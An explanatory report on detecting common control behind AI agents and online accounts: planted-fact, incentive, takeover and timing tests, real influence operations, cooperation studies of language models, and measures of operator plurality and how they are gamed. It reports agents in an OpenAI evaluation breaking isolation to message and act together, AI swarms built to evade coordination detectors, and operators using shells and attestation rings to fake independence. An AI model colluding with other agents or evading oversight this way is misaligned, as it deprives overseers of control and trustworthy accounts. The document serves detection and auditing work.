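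In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The institute's website had research papers, an index of countries and a list of affiliated experts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the list included at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that OpenAI sampled 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 copied the work of real academics.

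Someone who judged the institute by its documents would have counted many independent scholars, but an email to one of them could have exposed the institute. Reilly ranks attempted takeovers above documents as evidence because a party that can invent participants can also invent their paperwork, usually with little extra effort.

But contacting the participants does not always work. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described another false think tank, the Social Research Center in Latin America. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, its Russian operators had recruited local people who interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith. A caller would have reached real researchers who answered honestly but did not know who was in charge. To find the operator, a test has to reveal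 who can give the researchers instructions.

The table lists four such tests. The last only observes the agents, but like the others it relies on their behaviour rather than on documents.

| Test | What would suggest common control | Use on AI agents so far |
|---|---|---|
| Give one agent a unique, harmless fact | Another agent uses the fact | Apparently only proposed |
| Offer agents opposed incentives | They refuse gains that would cost the other more | Researchers have run games with opposed incentives, but apparently not to find common operators |
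| Attempt a takeover or withdrawal | One party can alter or stop both agents | Proposed by Reilly; a shutdown of Moltbook was an accidental withdrawal |
| Look for synchronised timing and targets | The agents repeatedly act on the same things within seconds | Tried on Moltbook |

### Planting a fact

To see whether agents share information, a tester can give each one a different email address containing eight random letters, then ask each to send a document to its address. If D, in the loan example, writes to the address that the tester gave only to C, D must have received that address from somewhere, because eight letters have about 209 billion combinations, too many for D to have guessed it.

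One explanation is that a single operator runs both agents and keeps one contact list for them. But C may have copied D into a message, or the two banks may use the same address-book service. C's operator could also have passed on the address to make a rival look connected.

The tester can check whether a shared service is the source by giving another address to an unrelated agent that uses the service. If C and D start using that address too, the service probably is the source. Even if the agents share no service, the test shows only that information moved between them, and the tester still has to find out who controls them.

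### Offering opposed incentives

Separate competitors will often take business from each other, but one operator gains nothing by moving business between its own agents. Suppose two agents sell credit reports that each cost 60 dollars to produce. Both charge 100 dollars, and a customer buys one report from each. The customer then privately offers to give one agent both orders if it lowers its price to 95 dollars.

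| | Profit if it refuses | Profit if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that receives the offer | 40 dollars | 70 dollars |
| Both agents together | 80 dollars | 70 dollars |

A separate operator gains 30 dollars by accepting the offer, but an operator that owns both agents loses 10 dollars. Repeated refusals of such offers are therefore a sign of common control.

An agent may also refuse because, for example, its instructions forbid discounts or it does not understand the offer. The tester should first make the same offer when the other seller is known to be unrelated. If the agent refuses then too, its refusal in the real test is only weak evidence that the two sellers are related.

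Collusion can produce the same refusals, because two separate firms may have agreed not to undercut each other. A larger offer helps to distinguish collusion from common control. If the customer orders ten times as many reports, a separate firm gains 300 dollars by undercutting the other, while an operator that runs both loses 100 dollars. Colluding firms that expect years of profit from their agreement may still refuse, so the gain from undercutting also has to exceed those future profits.

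### Attempting a takeover or withdrawal

Reilly's indicator of absorption resistance depends on attempted takeovers in a controlled setting. For example, to test whether Southbank controls Eastbank's agent, D, testers could set up a copy of the system with both banks' permission. Southbank's administrators would then try to change D's instructions, replace its keys or stop it without Eastbank's help. If they succeeded, Southbank would control D, whatever the banks' contracts said.

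A takeover can also succeed because of poor security. Moltbook's exposed database let anyone take over any agent, so a successful takeover there would not have been evidence of common control. An unconnected outsider should therefore attempt the same takeover. If the outsider also succeeds, the test has found a security vulnerability and doesn't show that the agents share an operator.

In a withdrawal test, one party disconnects its staff, accounts and servers while the testers watch which agents stop. Agents can also stop together because they share a supplier, so the testers need to rule that out (see "Testing for shared infrastructure"). Reilly also wants participants to schedule practice runs of leaving shared arrangements, because a fallback that nobody has tried often fails.

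Moltbook accidentally ran a withdrawal test when it went offline for about 44 hours after its security breach. Owners had to reconnect their agents because Moltbook had reset every login token. *The Moltbook Illusion* used the shutdown to check a method for distinguishing agents that post on a schedule from agents that a person prompts. The method divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. A value below 0.5 suggests a schedule, and a value above 1 suggests human prompting.

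The paper gives two conflicting accounts of which agents returned first after the restart. In one, agents with irregular timing did, making up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours, because scheduled agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage. In the other, scheduled agents returned first because they needed no manual set-up. The evidence is that their share of active agents rose from 9.2 percent around the time of the shutdown to 47.9 percent in the days after the restart. Both figures could be correct because they cover different periods, but the two explanations contradict each other.

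Knowing which agents reconnected in the same minute would be more useful for counting operators, because someone with fifty agents would probably reconnect them all with one script. The tester would still have to allow for the many unrelated owners who would reconnect as soon as the site reopened.

### Looking for synchronised timing and targets

*The Moltbook Illusion* also describes four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of the comments in its main analysis. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. At least 97 percent of the posts they chose had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60 percent for ordinary commenting. Nearly all their comments with usable timestamps date from 5 February 2026.

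The paper concludes from this that one person ran all four accounts. That is plausible, but the strength of the inference depends on what the accounts are compared with. Two unrelated accounts that each comment at a random moment in the hour after a post appears would comment within a minute of each other only about 3 percent of the time, but two unrelated programs that comment on every new post as soon as they see it would nearly always be that close. A fair baseline would use automated accounts that watch the same feed and are known to have separate operators. Unconnected agents with the same default schedule can also act at the same time, as can unconnected people who react to the same news.

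Comparing the comments' wording would not have singled out these accounts. Each account's comments were more varied than usual, with an average similarity of 0.157 compared with 0.258 for other accounts. Comments from different accounts in the group were about as similar (0.160) as comments from the same account. According to the paper, this could mean either several operators or one operator using varied instructions.

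The accounts also mostly stopped commenting at about the same time. Their share of all comments fell from 32.1 to 0.5 percent after Moltbook intervened. The shared timing adds little evidence of a common operator, because a platform can stop several unrelated accounts at once.

### How platforms find coordinated accounts

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) explains that detection usually looks for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. A typical method records which links, images and hashtags each account shares, and when. It then scores every pair of accounts for similarity, giving more weight to rare items, and keeps the pairs that score far above chance. Investigators examine the groups these pairs form.

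Language models make coordinated agents harder to detect. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. Such agents can also use local slang and post at different times, which removes much of the similarity that older detectors rely on.

Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University who co-wrote the *Science* paper, described an early example in Salon. In 2023, his team found more than 1,000 automated accounts on Twitter that promoted cryptocurrency scams. The operators had forgotten to remove posts in which ChatGPT refused an instruction and identified itself as an AI language model. Neither the team's own bot detector, Botometer, nor models trained to recognise AI-written text could distinguish these accounts from human ones. Menczer believes that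 more careful operators escaped notice.

Reliable error rates are scarce, partly because nobody has a complete list of coordinated accounts to check against. Winter and colleagues had the same problem with Tor's relays. Even a low rate of false alarms can make a detector's results hard to use. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts belong to coordinated networks, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 900 coordinated accounts and 990 others, so just over half of its flags would be false alarms.

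Real political movements can easily cause false alarms, because many people start posting about the same thing at once. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate these bursts. They recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms, where researchers know which accounts belong to the swarm. But a detector that works on a simulation may fail against an operator who behaves differently from the simulated one.

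Menczer still thinks that agents with a shared objective often leave patterns in their timing, connections and choice of topics. That seems reasonable, since agents that never pushed the same message or pursued the same target would be of little use to the operator. But the patterns may take longer to appear if the operator is patient.

### What a model provider can see

Operators who use a commercial model also leave a record with the company that runs it. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* reports that someone generated seven tweets with one prompt and that six X accounts then posted them. The accounts had between 827 and more than 600,000 followers. On X, the tweets might have looked unrelated, but OpenAI could match them to a single prompt.

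Such a match shows a common source of text, but not necessarily a common operator. OpenAI could not confirm exactly how all the text reached the accounts, and some of them also posted material that its models had not written. One person might have run all six accounts, or supplied text to several clients. Operators can avoid this kind of detection by running a model on their own computers.

OpenAI's October report also describes an Iranian campaign aimed at news outlets. According to CNA, the campaign used seven fictitious journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. A search for large clusters of similar accounts could easily miss seven writers at different outlets. In at least one case, a platform's location information showed that the writer's social media accounts were in Iran. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using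 ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories in established media appeared to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts.

OpenAI could also see private reports from the Russian operation, because its operators used ChatGPT to write them for their superiors. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian news report that relays NBC News, some of these reports discussed salaries, hiring and firing. OpenAI inferred that the Russians probably controlled the Social Research Center rather than just working with it. Such reports are stronger evidence than matching wording, because they concern the power to give orders.

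Private reports can also be false. According to CNA, the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had not been involved. An investigator who believed every claim would have attributed other people's activity to this operation. The operation's salary reports were probably more reliable, since the operators had less reason to invent them.

### Three causes of matching behaviour

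Agents may act alike because one operator directs them, because separate operators have agreed to cooperate, or because similar models reach the same decision without any contact.

| Cause | Evidence that would favour it | How to treat the agents in a vote |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | The same party can change both agents' instructions | As one participant |
| Collusion | Separate parties control the agents and have communicated or made an agreement | As separate participants who may vote as a bloc |
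| Like decisions | Fresh copies of the models make the same choices without contact | As separate participants |

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, sampling each decision ten times. Each of the two players in this game does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Eight of the nine models, from seven developers, defected almost every time. If each model had been a separate agent, a tester could have seen eight agents make nearly identical choices without sharing an operator or having agreed on what to do.

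Kundu and colleagues then told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80, in 70 percent of its answers, but went back to defecting at higher scores.

Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that a player who did not match them would defect. Suppose each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. If the probability of a match is *p*, cooperating yields 3*p* on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperation is better whenever *p* is above one third. Two agents can both make this calculation without communicating.

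In the test with opposed incentives, two agents that run the same model may refuse to harm each other because each expects the other to reason as it does, and a tester could mistake this for common control. The similarity does not have to be real, since Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. However, the researchers supplied the scores in this experiment, and cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, so agents in ordinary markets may behave differently.

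Agents can also agree because one option stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two agents that cannot communicate and must each choose a number between 1 and 100. A match on 50 is weaker evidence of contact than a match on 83.

To account for agents that decide alike without any contact, a tester can give the same questions to fresh copies of the agents' models, with the same instructions and information but no way to communicate. Suppose two agents make the same choice on 90 of 100 questions. If the fresh copies match on 88, the difference could easily be chance. If they match on only 60, the agents probably share something that the copies lack. The comparison works only if the tester knows which models and instructions the agents use, because a hidden difference in either could make it misleading.

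If the fresh copies cannot explain the match, the agents have either one operator or several that collude. Ownership records, takeover tests and private offers large enough to break an agreement can help to show which. Evidence of messages between the agents is not enough by itself, because they could exchange messages in either case.

Running agents in separate containers does not guarantee that they are independent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found this after the Hugging Face intrusion, in which supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged messages and acted together.

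### When a test finds nothing

A positive result can establish a link once the tester has excluded the innocent explanations. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the operator may have anticipated the test. An operator can give each agent a separate memory so that planted facts do not spread. In the credit-report example, the operator can accept the customer's offer and look independent for only 10 dollars.

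Operators already take precautions to hide coordination between accounts. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* describes an operation whose internal guidance called for handling each account separately so that Facebook would not detect the coordination. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that the operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

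Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that two agents share an operator. The test wrongly links 1 percent of unrelated pairs. It detects 60 percent of linked pairs if the operator has not prepared for the test, but only 10 percent if the operator has.

| | Probability of a common operator after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared operator | 98% | 29% |
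| Prepared operator | 91% | 48% |

A negative result is very weak evidence that agents are independent if their operator prepared for the test. Testers should therefore report that they found no link, rather than that the agents are independent. They should also report how much the operator could have known about the test beforehand.

Testers can make it harder for operators to prepare by running tests at random times and hiding them in ordinary work. Repeating the tests also helps, because an operator who makes a revealing mistake in 2 percent of trials has about an 87 percent chance of making at least one in 100 independent trials. But repetition also raises the chance of a false link. A test that wrongly links an unrelated pair in 0.1 percent of trials has about a 10 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100, so testers should retest any positive result with a new fact or offer before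 relying on it.

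## Combining the tests into a reported number

Suppose an auditor has tested twelve identifiers on a marketplace. Each accounts for a twelfth of the activity, and she has found six operators, two base models and three hosts behind them.

| Operator | Identifiers | Base model | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 6 | X | Four on host 1, two on host 2 |
| Birch | 2 | One on X, one on Y | 2 |
| Cedar | 1 | X | 1 |
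| Dogwood | 1 | X | 1 |
| Elm | 1 | Y | 3 |
| Fir | 1 | Y | 3 |

Because all twelve are equally active, the effective number is 12² divided by the sum of the squared group sizes. For operators this is 144 / (36 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 3.27.

| What the auditor counts | Group sizes | Effective number | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 6, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.27 | 50% |
| Base models | 9, 3 | 1.6 | 75% |
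| Hosts | 6, 4, 2 | 2.57 | 50% |

Now suppose that Birch and Cedar have the same nominee shareholder and neither agreed to a withdrawal test, so the auditor can't show that they are separate. If they are one operator, the group sizes become 6, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the effective number falls to 144/48, or 3.0. She should report a range of 3.0 to 3.27 operators.

The range is narrow because it covers only one doubt, and it is not a margin of error. If Elm secretly works for Alder and nobody suspects it, the sizes are 7, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which makes the true figure 2.57, well below the range. Alder would also have seven of the twelve votes, a majority. The auditor should list the pairs she could not resolve and the tests she ran, because a small change in the effective number can accompany a change in who wins a vote.

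### What an average hides

The three effective numbers average 2.48. A rival marketplace would have the same average if it had the same hosts but the other two rows were swapped, so that operators held 9 and 3 identifiers and base models 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. One operator there would win every vote, but a flaw in the most common model would affect only half the agents. In the original marketplace, no operator has a majority, but a flaw in model X would affect three quarters of the agents.

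Someone worried about votes and someone worried about a flawed model would rank the two marketplaces in opposite orders. Averaging gives both marketplaces the same score, and a composite such as Reilly's index could do the same, so the auditor should publish the individual rows of results.

### How merging chains a population together

A cautious auditor might instead merge any identifiers that share an operator, model or host. This gives an effective number of 1, even though 24 of the 66 possible pairs share none of the three, because the rule also merges agents that are linked only through others. For example, Cedar's agent shares model X with one of Birch's agents, and Birch's other agent shares model Y with Fir's. Birch's two agents share an operator, so the rule merges Cedar's agent with Fir's although they have nothing in common.

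People who match duplicate records call this kind of chaining transitive closure. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured how badly it can go wrong when there is more than one kind of link. They studied collections of written instructions, in which related passages have to stay together when researchers divide the text into training and test sets. In a collection of government-service documents, the largest group held 1.3 percent of the collection when they linked passages with nearly identical wording, and 1.6 percent when they linked passages from the same document. When they linked passages that met either condition, the largest group held 98.8 percent of the collection, and the effective number of groups fell to 1.02.

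Only two of their six collections collapsed like this, and they had picked one of those two because they already knew it would. In another collection, the largest group reached just 1.5 percent. An auditor still can't rule out collapse by checking each kind of link separately.

A single kind of link can also wrongly merge separate parties if there are enough such links. When someone spends part of a Bitcoin holding, the remainder usually goes to a new address they own, as change. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) describes a classifier that identifies this change so that researchers can merge the new address with the old ones. At the chosen setting, its false positive rate was about 0.044 percent, but merging addresses based on its output still produced one group of 223.9 million addresses, which included 113 of 273 known businesses and other entities.

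To remedy this, a second rule prevented the payer's group and the recipient's group from ever merging if the classifier was confident that a transaction paid somebody else. Known entities then merged wrongly in only seven cases, though the rule probably blocked some correct merges too.

Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, recommend something similar for business records. In their example, a restaurant record that contains only a name matches both a Portland branch and a Seattle branch, so chaining joins the two branches. On a set of five million records, chaining cut their accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.667 to 0.002. On a set of bibliographic records, it raised the score from 0.321 to 0.885, because many true matches were only indirect. They conclude that chaining is safe when more than 90 percent of the original matches are correct, but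 on a set of place names where 99.4 percent were correct, it still lowered the score from 0.889 to 0.771.

Their safer method directly compares up to three representatives of each group and blocks the merge if any comparison fails. It raised the place-name score to 0.972.

Unlike restaurants, however, Sybil operators try to pass for more than one party. If a different phone number is enough to block a merge, Alder will buy six phone numbers. An operator can even arrange payments between its own accounts, so the evidence that kept Bitcoin groups apart can also be faked. Only evidence that is hard to fake, such as verified ownership, should block a merge. The auditor should also keep operator links, model links and host links in separate calculations, which removes the chain from Cedar to Fir.

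### Partial similarity

Two models that share half their training data fall somewhere between one lineage and two. The simplest way to count them is to set a similarity cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, two agents with a similarity of 0.79 count as two, and with 0.81 they count as one. Correlation clustering, which *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes, is a gentler way to group agents than transitive closure. It searches for the grouping that keeps the most links inside groups and the most non-links between them, but it still puts each pair either in the same group or in different ones, with nothing in between.

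Ecologists have the same difficulty with species. Six kinds of barnacle are less diverse than six unrelated animals, but an ordinary effective number treats them alike. In 2012 Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, proposed a family of measures that take similarity into account. The member closest to the effective number in this report is

*D* = 1 / Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ *Z*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agent *i* and *Z*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of agents *i* and *j*, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The double sum is the average similarity of two agents drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw. If different agents have nothing in common, the sum is just the HHI.

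For two equally active agents with similarity *z*, the sum is ¼ + ¼ + 2 × ¼ × *z*, so

*D* = 2 / (1 + *z*)

| Similarity | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 |

This has the same form as the effective number for correlated reports, with similarity in place of correlation. If models X and Y in the marketplace have a similarity of 0.4, the effective number of models drops from 1.6 to 1.29. Similarity can only lower the figure. (*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which uses the measure on AI-generated images, has this the wrong way round.)

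Leinster and Cobbold's example of a biologist who reclassifies a species also describes a Sybil attack. Three species have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which gives an effective number of 2.17. The biologist then divides the largest into two species of 0.3 each. If the calculation treats the two new species as unrelated, the effective number rises to 3.57. If it gives them a similarity of 0.9, the number is 2.26, and at a similarity of 1 it stays at 2.17. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the similarities are information that a list of shares doesn't contain.

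Leinster and Cobbold also advise against publishing only one member of the family. The members differ in how much weight they give to small participants. Ignoring similarity, the figure for the marketplace's operators is 6 if every operator counts equally, 4.4 by the entropy-based version, 3.27 by the HHI-based version, and 2 if only the largest share matters. The steep drop from 6 to 2 shows that the marketplace has one large operator and several small ones.

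The weak point is how the similarities are obtained. A common method measures a distance *d* between two agents and converts it to a similarity with the formula *Z* = *e*^(−*ud*), where the analyst picks *u*. For two agents at distance 1, setting *u* to 1 gives an effective number of 1.46, and setting it to 3 gives 1.91. Leinster and Cobbold answer that diversity does depend on which characteristics one cares about. That is fair for ecology, and it matches the case for choosing one kind of independence before testing. But an operator can change the agents' characteristics to raise the count, which species in an ecological survey don't do. If the auditor measures similarity by writing style, an operator can lower it by adding a sentence to an agent's instructions.

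Uncertainty about whether two operators are the same belongs in the reported range, not in the formula, which is for partial similarity. If Birch and Cedar have an even chance of being one operator, the marketplace has either 3.0 or 3.27 operators. Entering 0.5 as their similarity gives 3.13, which is wrong in either case.

#### Clone-robust weights

Sometimes the aim is to combine agents' votes or estimates without letting near-copies outweigh the rest. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) treat agents as points in space, each covering the area within a chosen radius. They assign one vote to every spot in the covered area and divide it equally among the agents that cover that spot.

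Suppose three agents are at positions 0, 10 and 10.2 on a line, and each covers the points within a distance of 1. The agent at 0 covers 2 units alone. The two near-copies cover 2.2 units between them and split their 1.8-unit overlap equally. Dividing each agent's share by the total of 4.2 units gives weights of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The near-copies together get 52 percent of the vote, compared with 67 percent if each agent had one vote.

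Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that near-copies receive nearly equal weights and that adding a near-copy barely changes the weights of agents more than two radii away. The proofs hold for straight-line distance, and the user has to supply the agents' positions. Calculating the weights exactly is probably impractical for large populations, but random sampling gives a good estimate.

These weights shouldn't be used to count agents, because the effective number computed from 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 is 2.75, as if there were nearly three separate agents. They also don't stop an operator who can easily move its copies apart, since a copy at 13 instead of 10.2 gets a full third of the vote. Bara adds that near-identical reports may come from separate observations, in which case making them share weight discards evidence.

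For counting operators, hard groups with a range seem best, because an operator usually either controls an agent or doesn't. The similarity formula suits counting models, which can partly overlap. I would reserve clone-robust weights for voting and averaging.

### Who has to prove separateness

An auditor who can't tell whether two identifiers share an operator still has to decide how to count them. Suppose Cedar, Dogwood, Elm and Fir are anonymous, and she has verified only that Alder and Birch are separate. If she splits by default, she counts six operators with an effective number of 3.27. If she merges by default, she counts all four anonymous identifiers as Alder's because they might be, which makes the group sizes 10 and 2 and the effective number 1.38.

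Merging by default resists fabrication, because an operator gains nothing by hiding its ownership, and it gives honest operators a reason to produce evidence. But small operators pay more per agent for that evidence. If a check costs 600 dollars, Alder pays 100 dollars per agent and Fir pays 600. A dissident or whistleblower who runs one agent may be unable to identify herself at all, and the rule then fails to count her separately, even though a measure of plurality is meant to find participants like her. Splitting by default counts her without requiring her to identify herself, but it also rewards Alder for setting up companies that nobody can trace.

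For a decision about one pair, the choice depends on the probability *p* that they share an operator and on the cost of each mistake. Merging is better when

*p* > *M* / (*M* + *S*)

where *M* is the cost of a false merge and *S* the cost of a false split. If giving an operator an extra vote does four times as much harm as denying a real participant a vote, the auditor should merge when *p* exceeds 20 percent. If the costs are the other way round, she should wait until it exceeds 80 percent.

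A public claim is different from a decision about one participant, because a marketplace that advertises many independent operators chose to make the claim and profits from it. It should therefore have to support it. Reilly takes this view when he requires independence to be "assessable rather than asserted", but he also treats a missing attestation record as uninformative, not as a sign of guilt. These positions are compatible if unverified identifiers widen the reported range. The marketplace with four anonymous operators would then report 1.38 to 3.27, and Fir would keep its vote.

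### How operators game a published measure

Once customers or regulators care about the number, the obvious way to raise it is to create *shell participants*. If Alder puts each of its six agents in a separate company, the marketplace appears to have eleven operators, and the effective number rises from 3.27 to 10.3.

*Reciprocal attestations* make the shells more convincing. Each of the six companies signs a statement that the next one is independent, and the last signs for the first. Every record has a signer other than its subject, so an auditor who checks the records one at a time will find nothing wrong. The auditor should map who signed for whom and disregard any ring without outside support.

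*Selective disclosure* needs no false statement. The marketplace can publish its figure of 3.27 operators and leave out its figure of 1.6 models. It can also describe Alder's agents as internal and exclude them, which leaves five operators with an effective number of 4.5. Reilly therefore forbids comparisons between figures that cover different populations. He also warns that whoever keeps the records can backdate or omit some, so he wants at least two independent custodians, so that a discrepancy between their records exposes the tampering.

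Even accurate records can mislead. Reilly describes a large participant that meets every condition and then cites its own attestations as evidence that concentration elsewhere is harmless.

### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attesters | Vouching for oneself | Fees, which weigh most on small operators |
| Expiry dates | Relying on a record from before a sale or merger | Repeated checks, and gaps when a renewal is late |
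| Published components | Hiding a weak figure in an average | Exposure of business information, and a guide to which figure to inflate |
| No pass mark | Doing just enough to pass | No ready answer for buyers who need a yes or no |

Outside attesters can themselves be too few or too dependent. If one firm checks all six operators, its mistakes affect every row. If the operators choose and pay that firm, it has a reason not to look hard. A buyer who pays for the check removes that incentive but has less access.

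Operators pay for a new check each time a record expires. At 600 dollars a check, six operators with six-month records pay 7,200 dollars a year in total. If Fir renews late, the published number falls even though no participant has left, so the auditor should list lapsed records separately.

The marketplace example shows how a company can game a pass mark. Suppose a regulator requires an effective number of at least 4. If Alder moves one of its six agents to a shell company, the apparent group sizes become 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. This raises the effective number to 4.24, which passes, although Alder still controls half the agents. For this reason, Reilly sets no threshold. That solves only part of the problem, because buyers who prefer higher numbers also reward the shell company, and a regulator eventually has to set a threshold. The regulator would do better to set one for a single kind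 of dependence that matters for its decision, and to make the penalties for concealment larger than the gain from using a shell company.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cryptographic proof

Operators can have honest reasons to refuse disclosure. A list that connects agents to their owners can expose a person's other pseudonyms, and a developer's weights and training data are often its most valuable property. Reilly suggests publishing labels for models and datasets instead of their contents, with as little detail as possible where a participant is a human. Even from a label, a rival may learn which base model a company bought. In a small population, the group sizes alone can identify someone. If only one company is known to run six agents, readers who see the group sizes 6, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 can tell that the largest group belongs to that company.

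A confidential auditor can see everything and publish only the totals. Everyone else then has to trust that auditor.

Zero-knowledge proofs could also let the auditor calculate the group sizes without learning any operator's name. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A registrar could check each operator once and issue a signed credential that contains a secret owner number. As with a personhood credential, all of an operator's agents on the marketplace would carry the same code, and a zero-knowledge proof would show that the code came from a valid credential.

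The proof would show that two registered numbers differ, but not that their operators do. If Alder registered six companies and the registrar failed to notice that it owned them all, Alder would have six numbers and six valid proofs. Cryptography can keep the registrar's records private, but it can't correct errors in them. Xia and colleagues also want agent registration that does not centralise trust in a single registrar. With several registrars, someone has to make sure that one owner doesn't receive a number from each.

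*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) has a similar gap. It proposes a way to show that an agent's output closely matches a repeat run of its declared model, without disclosing the prompts or the outputs. The proof does not establish that the declared model produced the repeat run, so the auditor has to trust the service that ran it. Only the chosen auditor can check the proof, which protects the operator but means the public has to trust the auditor.

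Separate lineage is even harder to prove. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes proofs that a provider ran a model correctly, without revealing the weights. Two providers might extend this to show that their weights differ. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a model and its direct descendant would pass this test too. A useful proof would have to show that neither model descends from the other or from a common ancestor, and no existing lineage test can establish that, even with full access to the weights.

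### A checklist for someone else's claim

- *What does the number count?* "Forty independent agents" could refer to names, operators, models, hosts or sources of evidence. It should be the kind that matters for the decision.
- *Who is in the population?* Ask which agents the claimant left out, and whether the shares measure agents, actions or money.
- *What evidence separates the participants?* Different names, keys, addresses and writing styles are cheap. Verified ownership and attempted takeovers are better.
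- *How did the claimant group them?* Ask for the group sizes, recalculate the effective number, and check whether one weak link joins or divides large groups.
- *What is the largest share?* An effective number of 3.27 is compatible with one operator holding half the votes.
- *What happens to the doubtful cases?* Look for a range and a list of unresolved pairs. A single exact figure for an anonymous population is a bad sign.
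- *Who signed, who paid them, and when?* Discount rings of mutual attestation and anything that has expired.
- *Could the operators prepare?* If they knew the tests in advance, "no link found" is weak evidence of separateness.
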